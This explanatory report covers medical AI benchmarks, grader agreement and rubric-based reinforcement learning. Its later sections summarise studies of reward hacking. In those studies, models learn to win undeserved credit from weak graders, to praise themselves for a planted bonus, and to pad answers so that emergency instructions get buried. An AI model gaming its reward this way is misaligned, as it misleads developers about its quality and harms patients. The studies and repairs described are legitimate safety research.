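Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. For *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians separately judged whether answers from 11 models met the same criteria, and each group made 82,500 decisions. Their agreement, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model wrote the answers. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" decisions and equals 1 when two sets of decisions match completely.

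Much of the disagreement was about how explicit an answer has to be. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and high blood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview that mentioned the warning signs, but it left several instructions implicit or very general, such as exactly when to seek emergency care. The two groups' agreement on this answer was only 0.253. The criterion "tells the patient to call an ambulance if the chest pain returns" would leave less room for disagreement than "covers emergencies".

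A model used as a grader makes mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1, the grader for HealthBench, agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. The two-model panel in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding* matched physicians' decisions 82.5% of the time. At that rate, if its errors were independent, the panel would get all four decisions on the malaria rubric right 46% of the time. A single error on the malaria test would change the score by 0.5.

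Averaging over thousands of conversations removes most random grading errors but not consistent ones. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (0.759, compared with an average of 0.772), but it marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Its scores are therefore too low by the physicians' standards.

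A different grader can also shift some models more than others. Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini, a cheaper grader, on 250 conversations. o3 scored 50.5%, down from the 60% OpenAI had reported, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 2% to 20.5%. The small sample explains some of the change, but not most of it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found a smaller difference for MDIA, which scored 62.7% with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

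Alibaba trained a small grader on physicians' decisions, and its agreement with physicians rose to 0.826. This suggests that a grader can learn local standards from examples. A simpler fix for the malaria rubric is to put the facts into the criteria. A grader may guess whether a drug is "on the national list", but it can easily check an answer against a list of named drugs.

### Whose practice a rubric represents

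Rubrics also reflect the habits of the people who write them. This can go wrong, as it did when the Indian chatbot lost marks over a list of fish on the US market. HealthBench's physicians have practised in 60 countries, but that doesn't show who wrote the criteria for any one conversation.

A national benchmark can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Attending physicians at tertiary hospitals, which are large specialist centres, wrote about 1,800 of the 2,500 cases in *ClinConsensus*. They know Chinese guidelines and drug approvals, but many may have little experience of a village clinic. Some of the general criteria cover local resources and access to care, which helps if the rubric writer knows what those resources are. A nurse who works at the clinic is better placed to know, for example, that the rapid tests have run out.

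Companies also write many of the tests used to evaluate their own products. OpenAI wrote HealthBench, used its own model as the grader, and published HealthBench Professional alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians. Alibaba's benchmark ranks its own Qwen models, and Qwen3.5 Plus enters the top three when Alibaba's grader replaces GPT-5.1. Alibaba's grader agrees with physicians more closely than GPT-5.1 does, so the new ranking may be more accurate. Canvas Medical paid the clinicians who wrote the rubrics for Hyperscribe.

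This matters even if nobody cheats, because the company decides which tasks to include and how many points each is worth, and it knows what its users ask and what its models do well. If it sells mainly to US hospitals, it has little reason to spend physicians' time on clinics without laboratories.

OpenAI has published its benchmarks, so outsiders can check them. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) took the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health and averaged the verdicts of three graders. The top five models, from four companies, scored between 61.0% and 62.7%, too close to separate. OpenAI's models came second and fifth, so they had no obvious advantage. But all three graders used OpenAI's rubrics, so the study can't show whether OpenAI chose the right criteria. McKinney and colleagues also warn that published test questions can end up in later models' training data.

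A clinic could reuse the public conversations and write its own criteria. Shah and colleagues' clinicians spent about 18 minutes on each accepted rubric, so one nurse could write around 25 in a working day. With 25 cases, the clinic could detect only large differences between models, but it should quickly notice if a model keeps ordering blood cultures when the clinic has no laboratory.

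## Turning a rubric into a training reward

A developer can also use a clinic's rubrics to train a model. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the training software gives the model a prompt, such as the nurse's question about a feverish child, that has its own grading criteria. The model writes several answers, often 8 or 16, with enough randomness to make them differ. A grader checks each answer against the criteria, and a formula combines the results into one reward per answer. The software then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. It repeats this for thousands of prompts.

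### From verdicts to a reward

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses the HealthBench score as the reward. Written out criterion by criterion, the formula is:

reward = (w1 × m1 + w2 × m2 + … + wK × mK) / (sum of the positive weights)

Each w is a criterion's weight, which can be negative, and each m is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Under the rubric for the clinic without a laboratory, an answer might recommend a rapid malaria test (+8) and name the danger signs (+5), but also order a blood culture (−6) and miss the points for the drug. Its reward is (8 + 5 − 6)/16, or 0.44. The same answer without the blood culture gets 13/16, or 0.81, so training will favour leaving the culture out.

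### How GRPO compares answers

Most of the systems described here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of about 0.224.

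| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

The software then makes each token (a word or part of a word) in the top two answers more likely and each token in the bottom two less likely, adjusting more strongly for larger advantages. Developers usually limit the size of each step. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has risen by 28%, or to lower it further once it has fallen by 20%. It also uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which would turn the advantages above into ±1.16 and ±0.39.

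Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a good sentence about danger signs becomes less likely if the rest of the answer is poor. Only averaging over many groups corrects this.

Because GRPO scores each answer only relative to the others in its group, rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would give the same advantages as the rewards in the table. A criterion that all or none of the answers meet has no effect. If the model never asks the nurse what tests the clinic has, giving points for asking won't teach it to ask. The developer would first have to fine-tune it on examples in which a model does ask.

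### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, based on a reference answer. GPT-4o mini graded 16 answers per question.

"Rubrics as Rewards" tested two ways of computing the reward. One added up the weights of the criteria an answer met, and the other showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall. On HealthBench, training with it gave scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with a 1–10 rating made without a rubric. But with a single rating the grader decides how much each criterion counts, so a developer can't set the penalty for ordering an unavailable test.

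In a smaller experiment, they trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's 1–10 rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
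| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model were about as useful as physicians' rubrics, but only when the model had a good answer to work from. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. In the main tests, GPT-4o mini both set the rewards and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning what that grader scores highly.

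The 20,000 questions also include little about the care setting. They average 45 words, and half are about diagnosis. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man needs, given his weight and blood chemistry, with no information about where he is or who is treating him.

### Health-SCORE's reusable criteria

Writing a rubric for every case is expensive, and the rubric doesn't carry over to the next case. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), from the US health company Optum, looked for reusable criteria. The team started with the criteria physicians had written for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as writing up notes. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts revised the groups, which left 29 general criteria, such as not inventing clinical information and asking for clarification when something is missing.

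For each prompt, a language model rates how relevant each of the 29 criteria is, and the system keeps the most relevant, about 11 or 12 on average. An answer gets +1 for each good thing it does and −1 for each bad thing, and the reward is the average over the selected criteria. All criteria count equally, so giving harmful advice lowers the reward by the same amount as being long-winded.

Yang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and tested them on other HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 grading against the physicians' original rubrics. On health data tasks, the smaller model scored 0.345 when trained with Health-SCORE, 0.321 when a model wrote a new rubric for each training prompt, and 0.278 when the only criterion was to follow the user's instructions. Training with the physicians' own rubrics gave similar results to Health-SCORE. Health-SCORE also did best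 on a Chinese benchmark, translated into English, that wasn't used to develop its 29 criteria.

The models saw the selected criteria in their prompts during training, so the reward may not be the only cause of the result. The result still suggests that a developer can reuse much of what physicians wrote.

None of the 29 criteria covers where the patient is, what resources the clinic has or who is giving the care. One requires the latest clinical guidelines, but the country isn't specified, so a grader could accept England's advice on sore throats for a high-risk child in Auckland. These gaps may be partly because the criteria come from health data tasks. Applying the same method to HealthBench's global health conversations might produce reusable criteria about local resources.

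### ConRub-Med's agreed criteria

If a model writes a wrong criterion for a question, training will push every answer to that question in the wrong direction. To reduce this risk, Zhu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group, had GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria per question. A fourth model removed errors and grouped criteria that meant the same thing, and the system kept only those that all three models had proposed. It then added two general criteria, on factual correctness and appropriateness, to every rubric.

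The grader, Qwen3-32B, marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). The reward is the average of these marks, minus a penalty for very long answers. An answer that omits the dose therefore scores higher on that criterion than one that gives the wrong dose, whereas yes-or-no grading would give both zero.

When all eight answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happened in 2.8% of groups during the first pass through the data and 7.7% during the third, as more answers got full marks. In these cases, the grader compares the answers in pairs, judging each pair twice with the order reversed the second time. If it picks the same winner both times, the winner gets an advantage of +1 and the loser −1.

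They trained Qwen3-4B on 5,166 prompts, most of them from Gunjal and colleagues' collection, and added one part of the method at a time.

| Version | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3% |
| Criteria from one model | 23.6–26.0% |
| Criteria agreed by three models | 32.7% |
| Wrong statements cost points | 36.4% |
| Pairwise comparison of ties | 39.0% |

Each version had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The model also got worse at some things. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as format requirements, fell from 87% to 75%.

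### Cost, generality and fit

At the prices in the Hyperscribe study, rubrics for ConRub-Med's 5,166 prompts would cost about $152,000 if clinicians wrote them and $100 if one model did. Yang and colleagues point out that two experts checked the Health-SCORE criteria in several weeks, while HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. But the 29 Health-SCORE criteria summarize those physicians' work, so they also depend on those 11 months.

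A criterion that works in every setting usually requires some judgement from the grader. "Recommends appropriate tests" applies to both the rural clinic and the hospital, but the grader has to work out which tests are appropriate in each. A more specific criterion, such as "Does a rapid malaria test before treating", is easy to check, but it would wrongly penalise a response that recommends a blood film at the hospital.

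Writing criteria for a specific case isn't enough if the writer lacks the relevant knowledge. In Yang and colleagues' tests, reusable criteria from physicians beat case-specific criteria that a model wrote by itself. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, giving the model a reference answer raised the score by about four points. For the rural clinic, the equivalent would be a list of its available tests and drugs.

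Developers can also cut costs by training on a single specialty. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B only on the heart questions in Gunjal and colleagues' collection, with a large model as the grader. On 500 heart-related HealthBench examples, its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.2%, close to the 50.8% achieved by the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. A clinician rated 61% of its answers acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. Training ran on one workstation, partly because GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict rewards. A hospital or university could afford similar training for one specialty, though it would still need to add its own local facts.

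### Criteria that apply only in some settings

The formula lets a developer merge the clinic's and the hospital's rubrics into one list and label each criterion with the settings where it applies. The penalty for ordering laboratory tests would apply only at sites without a laboratory, and the points for a blood culture only at sites with one. The criterion on danger signs would apply everywhere. For each training case, the software would use only the criteria for that setting and divide the score by the sum of their positive weights.

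Health-SCORE already selects criteria for each prompt, but by relevance to the conversation rather than by setting. When Yang and colleagues used all 29 criteria for every prompt instead, Qwen3-8B's score on health data tasks fell from 0.345 to 0.051. The model that selects the criteria agreed with the physicians' choices 83% of the time, so it makes a fair number of mistakes. A developer selecting criteria by setting could avoid these mistakes by storing the facts about the site with each case.

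The model also needs those facts in its prompt, or a way to request them. Otherwise it receives the same question from both sites, and a blood culture sometimes earns points and sometimes loses them, with nothing in the prompt to explain the difference. It would probably learn the answer that suits the setting more common in the training data.

### Heavier penalties for dangerous errors

On the clinic's rubric, an otherwise perfect answer with a 6-point penalty scores 10/16, or 0.63, while a short, safe answer that only recommends a rapid test scores 8/16, or 0.5. If the penalty is for giving ten times the right dose of the malaria drug, training would favour the answer with the overdose. A penalty of more than 8 points would make that answer score lower than the safe one, and a penalty of more than 16 would make it score lower than a blank answer.

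The right size depends partly on the setting. A pharmacist at the hospital may catch the mistake before the child gets the drug, while at the clinic the nurse may be the last person to check. Weights can also change during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts the weights of groups of criteria according to the errors the model is making, and reports better results on medical tasks than fixed rubrics. It changes the scoring in other ways too, so adjusting the weights may not explain the whole improvement.

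Penalties work only if they describe mistakes the model makes. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing the criteria about pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. They suggest that models are poor at predicting which errors matter, and that predicting them takes human experience. Nurses at the clinic could list the mistakes they have seen.

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used uneven penalties to train models to judge whether a prescription is safe for a particular synthetic patient. The largest penalty was for approving an unsafe prescription. The same reward had very different effects on models that had already learned from worked examples.

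| Model | Unsafe prescriptions caught | Safe prescriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 98.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 95.5% | 12.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B, before | 95.3% | 15.4% |
| ShieldGemma-2B, after | 98.4% | 40.1% |

For ShieldGemma-2B, each extra unsafe prescription caught came with about seven extra false alarms. A pharmacy with time to check every warning might accept that, by the same reasoning as for sepsis alerts. But the ratio would be far worse in a real pharmacy, where most prescriptions are safe, than in this dataset, where about half were unsafe. Qwen3-4B became less cautious under the same reward, so a developer has to measure a penalty's effect on each model.

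### Credit for asking

A rubric can give points for asking about the missing laboratory, but a developer can also reward questions more generally.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, Google's small medical model, on three simulated tasks: reviewing repeat prescriptions, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of a blood thinner. In each task, the model could ask for one finding at a time before choosing an action. The basic reward was the value of the action for that patient minus 0.03 for each question. For example, if the model asked three questions and chose an action worth 0.90, the reward was 0.81.

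Under this reward, the model often acted too early, sometimes after a single question. Murphy and Saenz then added credit for each question, equal to how much the reply reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. On the chest and abdominal pain task, this improved decisions in three separate training runs, even though the final test gave no credit for asking. However, only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk. In the dosing task, too much credit made the model ask too many questions. *ProMed* (2025) similarly rewards a medical model's questions for the information they provide.

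A reply can be informative without affecting what to do, so reducing uncertainty isn't quite the right aim for a clarifying question. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which is about questions on images rather than medicine, gives a clarifying question a reward of 0.5 if the reply changes the final answer and a penalty of 0.3 if it doesn't.

With those numbers, asking a question raises the average reward only if the reply changes the answer more than 37.5% of the time (0.3/0.8). Suppose the nurse's next patient needs penicillin, and one in ten such patients in the training data is allergic to it. Asking about allergies would lower the reward by an average of 0.22 points, so training would discourage a question that every clinic should ask. The developer could fix this by giving more credit when the wrong answer would do more harm. With a gain of 5 points for finding an allergy and the same loss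 of 0.3, asking would raise the average reward even if only one patient in 16 were allergic.

The same approach could cover questions about the site. Asking what tests the clinic has would earn credit if a clinic with a laboratory should get a different answer from one without, but asking for the clinic's name would not.

### Paired cases

A model trained only on cases from rural clinics might learn never to order a blood culture. To prevent this, a developer can write pairs of cases with the same child and symptoms but different settings, and give each case its own rubric. In the malaria example, Answer A (the rapid test) scored 1.0 at the clinic and 0.73 at the hospital, while Answer B (the laboratory tests) scored −0.06 and 0.86.

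| What the model does | Average score over the pair |
|---|---|
| Always gives Answer B | 0.40 |
| Always gives Answer A | 0.86 |
| Gives A at the clinic and B at the hospital | 0.93 |

On a test, a model that adapts its answer to the setting scores only slightly higher than one that always gives Answer A. GRPO gives this difference more weight in training. If the model gives each answer twice at the hospital, the two Bs get an advantage of +1 and the two As get −1, even though their rewards differ by only 0.13. At the clinic, the signs are reversed. The drawback is that GRPO magnifies small grading errors in the same way.

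Khosravi and colleagues' training data included cases that differed in a single fact about the patient or the prescription, along with other difficult cases. In a broader comparison, models trained with patient details were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than models trained in the same way without them. Removing the details or swapping them with another patient's made the trained models worse, so they were using the information. The researchers did not test whether pairs of cases that differ only in setting would work as well.

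A developer should also include pairs of cases in which the answer should stay the same. For example, the nurse's patient might come from a rich family in one case and a poor one in the other. If the rubrics for both cases give points for the same tests, a model that recommends fewer of them for the poorer child will lose points.

### What agreement leaves out

ConRub-Med keeps a criterion only if all three models propose it, which seems to remove weak criteria. Two medical experts, who didn't know where the criteria came from, each rated 99.3% of the agreed criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. But the experts reviewed only the final rubrics for 17 questions, not the criteria the rule had excluded, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can exclude useful ones.

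The rule is especially likely to drop local criteria. For the feverish child, all three models would probably propose testing for malaria and naming danger signs. Perhaps only one would propose penalising tests that the clinic can't do, so the rule would drop that criterion. The remaining rubric would be medically sound, but Answer B could score as well as Answer A. Three models may also make the same mistake, as Zhu and colleagues note. If all three were trained mostly on texts about well-equipped hospitals, they could agree on a blood culture.

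The drop in instruction following might be a sign of this problem. With agreed criteria and yes-or-no verdicts, the IFEval score fell to 45%, compared with 81% to 83% for criteria from a single model. Perhaps the three models' criteria matched on medical facts but not on the details of each user's request. But that can't be the whole explanation, because comparing tied answers in pairs raised the score to 75% with the same criteria.

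Agreement is a good test for general medical criteria, such as recognising danger signs, because many people and models have relevant knowledge. It is a poor test for whether a clinic has rapid malaria tests in stock, because the three models lack that information unless someone supplies it. A developer could therefore require agreement for the general criteria, take the local ones from the clinic's staff and stock records, and have a second member of staff check those for mistakes. The clinic is almost certainly right if the models' output contradicts it about what it has in stock. But if they differ on whether a child who can't drink needs urgent care, a clinician should review the question before either version enters the reward.

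## How models exploit medical rewards, and the repairs tried

Even after a clinician has reviewed a rubric, training can raise the reward while the answers get worse. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what developers wanted it to measure. In medical models, it has three main causes. The grader may credit things that an answer doesn't contain. The rubric may lack a criterion for something important. And if the reward adds up points, a model can make up the points it loses for missing an emergency by giving easy advice.

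### Graders that give undeserved credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, twice on about 12,500 medical questions, changing only the grader, which was either weak (GPT-4o mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the answers as a panel, using the same rubrics.

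Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just started to credit and calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. By the end of training, the panel judged that most of the weak grader's new credits were for content that was not in the answers. The rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the model's total score was false. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points under the weak grader.

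The weak grader would have looked much safer in a check before training. On the untrained model's answers, it agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, and only 10% of its verdicts gave undeserved credit. Training then made the kinds of answers that received such credit more common. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a model it is training.

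The model also did worse under the weak grader on HealthBench, an outside test. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong grader, it ended at 31.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts and found that the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

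Planting a known fault in the grader avoids this uncertainty. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer praised itself. After training on HealthBench with this bonus, Qwen3-4B praised itself more and its HealthBench score fell from 42.8% to 36.1%. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4%. A bonus for a particular format had no such effect on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced that format.

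### Three kinds of grading mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 undeserved credits, from medical and science questions, into three groups.

| Grader's mistake | Share | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36% | The criterion asks for two danger signs, fits and being unable to drink. The answer names only fits. |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 35% | The criterion requires asking where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines vary by region. |
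| Accepts a related point instead of the exact one | 29% | The criterion requires a rapid malaria test before treatment. The answer says only that malaria is common locally. |

The example about location comes from *MetaRubric*. A patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether this varied by region. The answer contained neither a schedule nor a question about where the patient lived, but it still got the credit. The other two examples are invented.

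The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Clearer criteria might help both graders. For example, splitting "names fits and being unable to drink" into two criteria would prevent a response from earning full credit by naming only one of the signs.

*MetaRubric* found that some grading models often give credit for content an answer lacks. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o mini still gave the credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini 70%. GPT-5.5 may have left some relevant content behind, but probably not often enough to explain these rates.

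These mistakes are especially harmful when a rubric is meant to teach a model about its setting. If a model earns the same credit for saying "guidelines vary by region" as for asking where the patient lives, training gives it no incentive to ask.

### A signal for when to stop

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have the model write answers. They then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric in its prompt:

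gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the answers the model writes without seeing the rubric become more like those it would write with it. When the gap stops closing, the model has probably stopped improving. With the weak medical grader, the gap stopped closing at step 250, when the panel's score also peaked, but the weak grader's score kept rising until about the end of training.

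Stopping training at the right time helps only a little. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward instead lowered the panel's score by less than two points. Switching to the strong grader helped more, since even the best HealthBench score under the weak grader was below the final score under the strong one. The signal also uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't be used to detect a poor rubric.

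### Criteria that nobody wrote

A stronger grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it didn't.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without a rubric.

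| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. This is unsurprising, since the rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and met more of the criteria about what to include, but slightly fewer of those about what to avoid.

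Longer answers also contained more false claims. But the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how many inclusion criteria an answer met, so the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

The comparison without a rubric wasn't entirely neutral, because the panel was told to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The trained model might have scored better under other instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't retrain the model with more criteria about what to avoid, so they can't show that the missing criteria caused the decline.

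The 6-point penalty in the rural clinic's rubric covers something an answer should avoid. If it were removed, a model could add a blood culture, a blood count and a scan to every answer without losing points.

### Easy points that pay for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of the problem comes from adding up the points. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained on medical questions with a standard rubric reward and then scored on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular user. The model never trained on the consensus criteria.

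Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have reported an improvement. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model every 50 steps, more than half of the eventual loss in appropriateness had occurred by step 50 of 300.

In one test conversation, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." Physicians wrote two criteria for the reply. The first is that it should recommend care with enough urgency, without causing alarm or burying the referral in a long text. The second is that it should either ask for the missing facts that decide whether this is an emergency or explain what to do in each likely case. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words, and failed both criteria.

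A simple calculation shows why training can favour such answers. Suppose a parent says their baby has a fever and is hard to wake. The rubric and answers in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get emergency help now | 10 | Yes | No | Yes, after a page of other advice |
| Says that being hard to wake is a danger sign | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
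| Says that a serious infection can cause fever | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests small, frequent feeds | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warns against aspirin | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 18/30 = 0.60 | 20/30 = 0.67 | 30/30 = 1.0 |

Answer A is short and tells the parent to take the baby to hospital. Answer B leaves out that instruction but gets a higher reward, because its three pieces of home advice are worth 12 points and the emergency instruction is worth only 10. Answer C gets full marks, though the parent may stop reading before reaching the instruction.

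The researchers also looked for this incentive before training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The table also gives the changes under ProRubric, the paper's proposed repair.

| Edit to the answer | Points added up | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
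| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the standard reward, naming an item raises the score substantially, adding a needless test does not lower it, and deleting the most important advice lowers it by less than a paraphrase raises it. A developer can check for these problems before training a model by editing responses and seeing how the reward changes. For the rural clinic, a useful edit would be to add a blood culture and see whether the reward falls.

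### Grouped criteria and failure clauses

ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or choosing tests. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a mistake, such as delaying urgent care, that loses all of that group's points. A language model writes the groups once, before training starts, and the rest of the training stays the same.

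In the fever example, the top three criteria could form an emergency group worth 18 points, and the three pieces of home advice could form a group worth 12. A suitable failure clause for the emergency group would be "fails if other advice comes before the instruction to get help".

| Reward | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added up | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Grouped | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
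| Grouped, with the failure clause | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Grouping ranks the short, safe answer above the one that misses the emergency, and the failure clause ranks it above the one that buries the instruction. Grouping also strengthens the incentive to add the emergency instruction to Answer B. The addition would raise the answer's reward by 0.60, because it completes the group, compared with 0.33 when points are simply added up.

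The paper compares several ways to change the reward. Each trained result is the average of three training runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Points added up, critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Grouped, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
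| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

ProRubric did better than the standard reward on both measures. The model trained with it wrote a reply to the parent of the feverish baby that was about half as long and met both of the physicians' criteria. But average appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the score was 62.5 before training, 29.5 with the standard reward and 45.8 with ProRubric.

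Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the problem. Giving critical criteria more weight also barely helped, though that is the obvious fix for the sum above. A penalty for drifting from the untrained model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage then rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little.

Grouping may not be necessary either. Asking the grader for one overall score worked about as well, which is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' results. But groups with failure clauses offer more control over particular mistakes. For example, a clinic could add "fails if the plan depends on a laboratory test" to the group on choosing tests.

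ProRubric also leaves part of the original incentive in place. Points from different groups still add up, so a model can make up for failing an emergency group by completing the others. In the editing test, deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points even under ProRubric. One likely reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group, so the deletion could not lower their score for it.

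All-or-nothing groups can also be unfair. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, an answer scores zero on the emergency group if it doesn't tell the patient not to eat or drink. An answer that sends the patient straight to hospital but omits this scores the same on that group as one that recommends staying at home.

Regrouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up points is part of the cause. Missing important criteria, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues give, could account for much of the rest. A failure clause addresses both problems because it adds something to avoid and stops other points in the group from making up for a failure to avoid it.

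Simple imitation did better than any of these rewards. When the researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on good answers from an existing collection, appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. However, the model's score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points. Imitation had come last in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, so the quality of the example answers may matter a lot. A developer should at least try imitation before building a complicated reward.

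### Checks for content and penalties for vague diagnoses

*MetaRubric* tries to make the grader check that the answer contains the required content. For each criterion, the grader gives three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. In the stent example, an answer that never asks where the patient lives should score 0 for content, so it would get no credit even if the grader scored the requirement as met.

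The method also rewrites vague criteria during training to make them more specific. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A clinic can make this kind of edit by hand for free.

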